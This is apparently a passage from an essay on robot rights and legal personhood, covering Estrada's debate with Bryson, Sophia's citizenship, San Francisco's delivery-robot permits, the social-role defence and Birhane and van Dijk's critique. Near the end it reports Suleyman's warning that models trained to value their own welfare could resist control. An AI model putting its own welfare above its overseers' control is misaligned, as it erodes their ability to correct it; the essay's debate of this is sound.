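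Estrada needs the comparison to support a stronger claim, that the line between humans and machines extends and entrenches older hierarchies of race and gender. The paper doesn't establish this, because it gives no case in which Bryson's rule that robots are products led anyone to treat a person as less than human. Estrada complains that Bryson has no example of a humanoid robot helping a company escape liability, so his own claim should be held to the same standard.

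Estrada also reads Bryson's chapter uncharitably in places. He condemns her for calling slavery and servitude "good and useful, … right and natural". The first phrase comes from her claim that having servants is good "provided no one is dehumanised", and the second from a separate claim about owning robots. Estrada quotes both claims in full a page earlier, but he drops the condition when he condemns her. He is more convincing when he says that she didn't consider how the metaphor would sound to people who identify with slaves rather than with their owners. Bryson largely concedes this in her later posts.

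The position Bryson defends is also weaker than human supremacy as Estrada defines it, a policy of always putting human interests first. He quotes a 2017 paper in which she and two co-authors say that the law should prefer human beings when "equally weighty" rights conflict. They call this tie-breaking rule a light thumb on the scale and accept the name speciesism for it. Her earlier chapter is closer to Estrada's description, since she says there that owners owe their robots nothing beyond the ordinary decency due to any artefact.

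### The citizenship in recent legal writing

Legal scholars now mention Sophia's citizenship mainly as a curiosity. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, groups it with the online "residency" that Tokyo gave a chatbot in 2017 and the European Parliament's proposal on electronic persons. He calls all three "publicity stunts rather than jurisprudential revolutions". That description fits Sophia well but seems unfair to the Parliament, which was trying to work out who should pay when a robot causes harm.

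Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could give AI legal personhood, but that none has to and none should for now. In his account, the law can make something a legal person because this is convenient, as with companies, or because the being deserves it. He rejects the first reason for AI because personhood could shield the people responsible for harm. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Business does not require AI personhood either, since the law already recognises contracts that software makes on somebody's behalf. He also finds the second reason insufficient so far, though he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every domain, might force lawyers to reconsider.

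Some legislatures have gone further and ruled out personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho was the first American state to do so, in a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah followed in 2024.

Governments still make such gestures, however. Albania has an AI "minister" called Diella, and in late 2025 the organisers of an anti-corruption conference in Vienna asked Bryson to join a panel with it. She replied that she would ask how its makers had built it, who was responsible for its actions, and what it meant to be a minister without legal personality. The organisers decided to have only human speakers.

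## Delivery robots and standing without a mind

Sophia's human face complicates arguments about how people should treat it, because anyone who thinks the robot deserves consideration may only be responding to its smile. Delivery robots mostly avoid this problem, since many are knee-high boxes on wheels. Estrada was defending delivery robots' rights in 2017, a year before "Sophia and her critics", so his position can't depend on Sophia's looks.

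In May 2017 Norman Yee, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, proposed banning delivery robots from the city's pavements. According to Darrow's *High-Tech Haven San Francisco May Kick Delivery Robots to the Curb* (2017), the worry was that the robots would get in the way of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Pedestrian groups supported the ban and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to KTVU's *SF's Proposed ban on delivery robots dropped in favor of permit program*. Yee settled for a permit system, which the supervisors approved that December.

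The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) lets companies test delivery robots on pavements but prohibits using them there for anything else. The robots must give way to pedestrians and bicycles, make a warning noise and travel at no more than three miles an hour. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* lists further limits: three robots per permit, nine in the city, and a human operator within 30 feet at all times. Companies may test only in districts zoned for production, design and repair. The permit holder is responsible for complying with these rules, and the ordinance gives the robot no rights or duties.

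### The rights Estrada has in mind

In his 2018 paper, Estrada asks whether delivery robots have a right to use public space and how far a ban would infringe that right. He also wants to protect them from abuse, since researchers have found that crowds often bully service robots. He isn't asking for them to have votes or citizenship, and he thinks it implausible that these machines can suffer in a way that matters morally.

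Estrada argues that such rights help align machines with people. He starts from Turing's remark that a machine needs contact with human beings to adapt to their standards. People control that contact because they can shut the machine out or attack it. Estrada infers that alignment requires limits on human behaviour as well as on machines. Rights for service robots would supply some of those limits, and he calls these rights fair because they encourage "an alignment of interests between humans and machines."

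Contact with pedestrians isn't enough to establish a robot's rights. A robot or its engineers can learn from pedestrians when the robot has only permission to be on the pavement. San Francisco's permits allow this, although nine robots in a few districts will meet fewer people than a company might like. The argument from contact also depends on somebody using the encounters to improve the robot. If the company only wants its parcels delivered, pedestrians may do all the adapting.

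The principle of fair play doesn't clearly settle whether the permits are fair either. Someone delivering food on foot needs no permit and doesn't count towards a limit of nine, so the robot seems to be treated more strictly. But KTVU quotes Yee as saying that the city doesn't allow bicycles or Segways on pavements, so the robot is treated better than a courier on a bicycle. Estrada's principle doesn't determine which courier is the right comparison, and that is most of what the city had to decide.

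Estrada rejects the comparison between service robots and service animals. Animals feel pain, and service animals help disabled people reach places that would otherwise be closed to them, whereas service robots, he says, help technology companies serve their clients.

Estrada borrows the idea of legal agency from a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White. A legal agent acts on behalf of somebody else, called the principal, and owes that principal loyalty, as a lawyer does to a client. The agent's right to operate depends on how faithfully it can represent the principal and on what the job involves. Estrada thinks this would let lawmakers decide what each kind of robot may do without first deciding whether it is a person. His examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars and social media bots.

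Estrada anticipates the complaint that this would create a permanent underclass, a "3/5th compromise for robots", a reference to the clause in the US Constitution that counted three-fifths of the enslaved population. Agency law grew partly out of slavery and indentured servitude. He answers that lawyers remain persons while they act for clients, and that robots could in time become principals too, first for other robots and eventually for themselves. The example of lawyers shows that an agent can also be a person, but not how a machine that starts out as only an agent would become anything more.

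It is also somewhat unclear who would hold the right. If a robot may use the pavement because it is carrying a company's parcels, the permission seems to belong to the company. Estrada leaves a full account to a work in progress with Chopra. Judging by its title, that work is about whether a robot ban violates robot rights.

### The social-role defence

Estrada had made a more general argument in a video in May 2017. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who was enthusiastic about it but only partly persuaded, summarised it that June in two premises:

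1. Some robots already take part in social life and are deeply incorporated into it.
2. Anything incorporated in this way deserves respect and substantial protection, whether or not it can feel joy or suffering.

If both are true, some existing robots deserve protection now. This argument, the social-role defence, is unusual because it covers simple machines. Most other defenders of robot rights have in mind future robots with minds something like those of people or animals.

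The second premise needs the most support. Estrada's examples were corpses and teddy bears. Neither can feel anything, but people think it is wrong, or at least creepy, to abuse them. Schwitzgebel pointed out that one can explain this without giving either of them rights, since the abuse may wrong the dead person or the relatives, or the child who owns the bear. He suggested flags, parks and historic buildings as better comparisons, because destroying one can harm a society and not just an owner. He thought the same might be true of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that crossed Canada and was then destroyed in Philadelphia, which dismayed the people following its journey.

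Schwitzgebel thought robots differ from buildings in an important way because they act, at least in the sense that it is reasonable to treat them as if they had goals, and that this gives them a richer place in social life. Still, he was inclined to think that any rights today's robots deserve come from human practices, as a flag's do, and that robots have no moral status apart from those practices. He thought Estrada wanted more than this and would need a further argument for it.

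Estrada replied in the comments to an anonymous reader who had said that property law already protected robots and that giving robots rights would mean giving them to every microcontroller. He answered that only some machines have social roles that call for protection. A thermostat might count as a social agent, but it does nothing that would make rights relevant. Delivery robots work among the public, and he described San Francisco's proposed ban as a robot rights issue because it concerned their standing to operate there.

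This answers the point about the microcontroller and partly answers the one about property, since owning a robot doesn't entitle anyone to send it down a public pavement. But it doesn't resolve Schwitzgebel's doubt. A social role might be a reason to protect a robot for its own sake or for the sake of the people around it, and in most cases both reasons would lead to the same rules. The rules would differ when the robot's presence is bad for people. Protection based on human interests would then lapse, while a robot with moral standing of its own would still have a claim to be weighed.

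### Why consciousness doesn't come into it

A social role depends on what a thing does and how others treat it, so nobody has to examine a delivery robot's internal workings to tell whether it has one. In his 2020 paper, Estrada adds that environmentalists value soil and water, which don't suffer, because living communities depend on them. He also cites the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who observes that American law protects horses but not cows from being slaughtered for food, although the two animals differ little biologically.

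The law can give a thing a status whether or not it has a mind. Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) traces American precedents for the legal personhood of companies and ships back to at least the nineteenth century. Delivery robots have received a more modest status. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) reports that ten states and Washington, D.C. had passed laws explicitly allowing them to operate, and some of these laws class them as pedestrians. But a legislature can call a robot a pedestrian for convenience, so these laws don't show that anyone owes the robot anything. Benjamin Hale, a philosopher in Harris's survey, argues that an artefact matters morally only if it is valuable to somebody, which is close to Schwitzgebel's view.

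Estrada could accept that a delivery robot feels nothing and still want a rule against kicking it. A 2026 dispute over the treatment of AI models, by contrast, was largely about whether they might experience anything. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic was banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban covers only extreme cases, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether the models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems aren't conscious and don't suffer. In *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (TechSpot, December 2026), he also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models trained to think their welfare matters would be very hard to control.

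### What the defence would mean for Sophia

Sophia may have a weaker claim under the social-role defence than a delivery robot. A delivery robot shares the pavement with strangers every day, while Sophia has mostly appeared at events that its makers and hosts arranged. But Sophia has a large following, as hitchBOT did, and people would be upset if somebody smashed it. That might justify more protection from vandalism than the company could already claim for its property.

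Standing without a mind wouldn't justify Sophia's Saudi citizenship, because nothing in the robot's work as a performer requires a nationality. It also wouldn't show that Sophia understood its lines or had the feelings its Twitter account described.

Legal agency would be more awkward for Hanson Robotics. Estrada includes public relations among the jobs that robots might do as agents, which fairly describes much of what Sophia does. If Sophia speaks on the company's behalf, the company should answer for what Sophia says, including the tweet about being hurt. Critics who wanted to hold the "puppeteers" responsible could accept this kind of robot rights without giving up their complaint.

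### The robot on the kerb ramp

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in chemical engineering at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane road when she found a delivery robot in her way. It belonged to Starship Technologies, which was introducing the robots on American campuses. In an essay that the National Center on Disability and Journalism reposted, she recalls that human handlers had usually followed the robots over the summer, but by then the robots were travelling alone. She had expected a frustrating encounter on a narrow pavement eventually, but had not realised how "dangerous, and dehumanizing" it might be.

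The robot was blocking the only accessible way onto the pavement as traffic approached, according to a local radio report quoted by The Spoon, a food technology site. Earlier that month, another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, had said that one of the robots blocked her on a pavement. The university and Starship took the robots off the streets while they reviewed what had happened. A later account quoted by Axios says the robot "partially blocked" the ramp, but that could easily be enough to stop a wheelchair.

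The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk made the case of delivery robots central to their criticism of robot rights. In *Robot Rights?* (2020), they object to asking whether robots have a right to public space and whether a ban would infringe it. They write that asking this is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim." Their wording is very close to that of Estrada's 2018 paper, although they don't cite him.

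They start from the idea that to be human is to live in a body among other people. Artefacts matter because they become part of how people act, as a cane does for someone who is blind. On this view, a robot is something through which people affect one another, not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They therefore see what happened to Ackerman as a company using a machine to take over part of a public space for profit, not as a conflict between two users of the pavement. In doing so, the company defeated the purpose of a ramp built to let wheelchair users get around by themselves.

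Birhane and van Dijk conclude that debating robot rights keeps attention on imaginary machines while real ones harm people, especially those with the least power. They contrast Sophia, which looks like the popular idea of an intelligent robot but has rudimentary abilities, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which maps people's homes but attracts less attention. They also point to the poorly paid workers who label the data that supposedly autonomous systems depend on.

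The claim about distraction is plausible, but the paper offers no evidence that people who discuss robot rights care less about wheelchair users or data workers, or that they would otherwise be working on those problems. It also applies less to Estrada than to writers who speculate about sentient machines, because he is discussing robots already on the street. The claim that robots can't have rights seems too strong if it includes legal rights, since companies have those without living in a body.

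Birhane and van Dijk later took up the comparison with companies in *Debunking Robot Rights* (2021), written with the law professor Frank Pasquale. The three call corporate rights the best analogy for robot rights and regard them as a warning, because in their view these rights have damaged American elections and the rights of workers and consumers. They want limits on machines, and say that the last thing such systems need is enforceable rights "to ensure persons defer to them." This is a better objection to Estrada, since a robot's right to use the pavement could well become a company's right to make pedestrians step aside.

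Ackerman's case doesn't refute fair play, however. People would expect a human courier who had stopped on the ramp to notice her and move, so a robot that stays put fails the ordinary standard for the job. The disability rights lawyer Haben Girma (2020) similarly tested a delivery robot by stopping in front of it with her guide dog. It halted about a foot from the dog's nose and waited, which avoids a collision but doesn't help someone who needs to get past. Estrada could argue that a robot that can't clear a ramp has no right to be on one, since his account of agency ties the right to operate to the demands of the role, but he doesn't say this in either paper.

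### Estrada's response and the essay's reception

Estrada responds to Birhane and van Dijk in a passing remark in the 2020 paper, citing them as evidence that human supremacy still finds support. He says that they fully agree with Bryson's focus on human well-being and differ from her only in holding that nobody can dehumanise something that was never human. This understates the disagreement, because they also call the whole debate about the status of robots, in which Bryson takes part, "completely misguided". Estrada doesn't mention Ackerman.

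Estrada objects to Bryson that concern for machines needn't come at people's expense. This could also answer the worry about distraction, since someone can care about both robots and wheelchair users. But it doesn't help when a robot and a wheelchair user both need a kerb ramp that has room for only one of them at a time.

Estrada wants AI ethics to start from actual conditions of oppression and try to reduce them, so his own method should have led him to the case of a disabled woman stuck in the road because of a company's robot. He does consider who bears the burden of delivery robots in another example. Kiwibots, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, paid people in Colombia less than two dollars an hour to steer its machines, which its owners said was above the local minimum wage. Birhane and van Dijk could have used the same example, which suggests that the two sides agree about more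 than his remark implies.

None of this is a response to "Sophia and her critics" itself. Schwitzgebel wrote a year before it appeared, and Birhane and van Dijk don't refer to it. Estrada cited the essay in 2020, but searches for its title found no published reply by anyone else.
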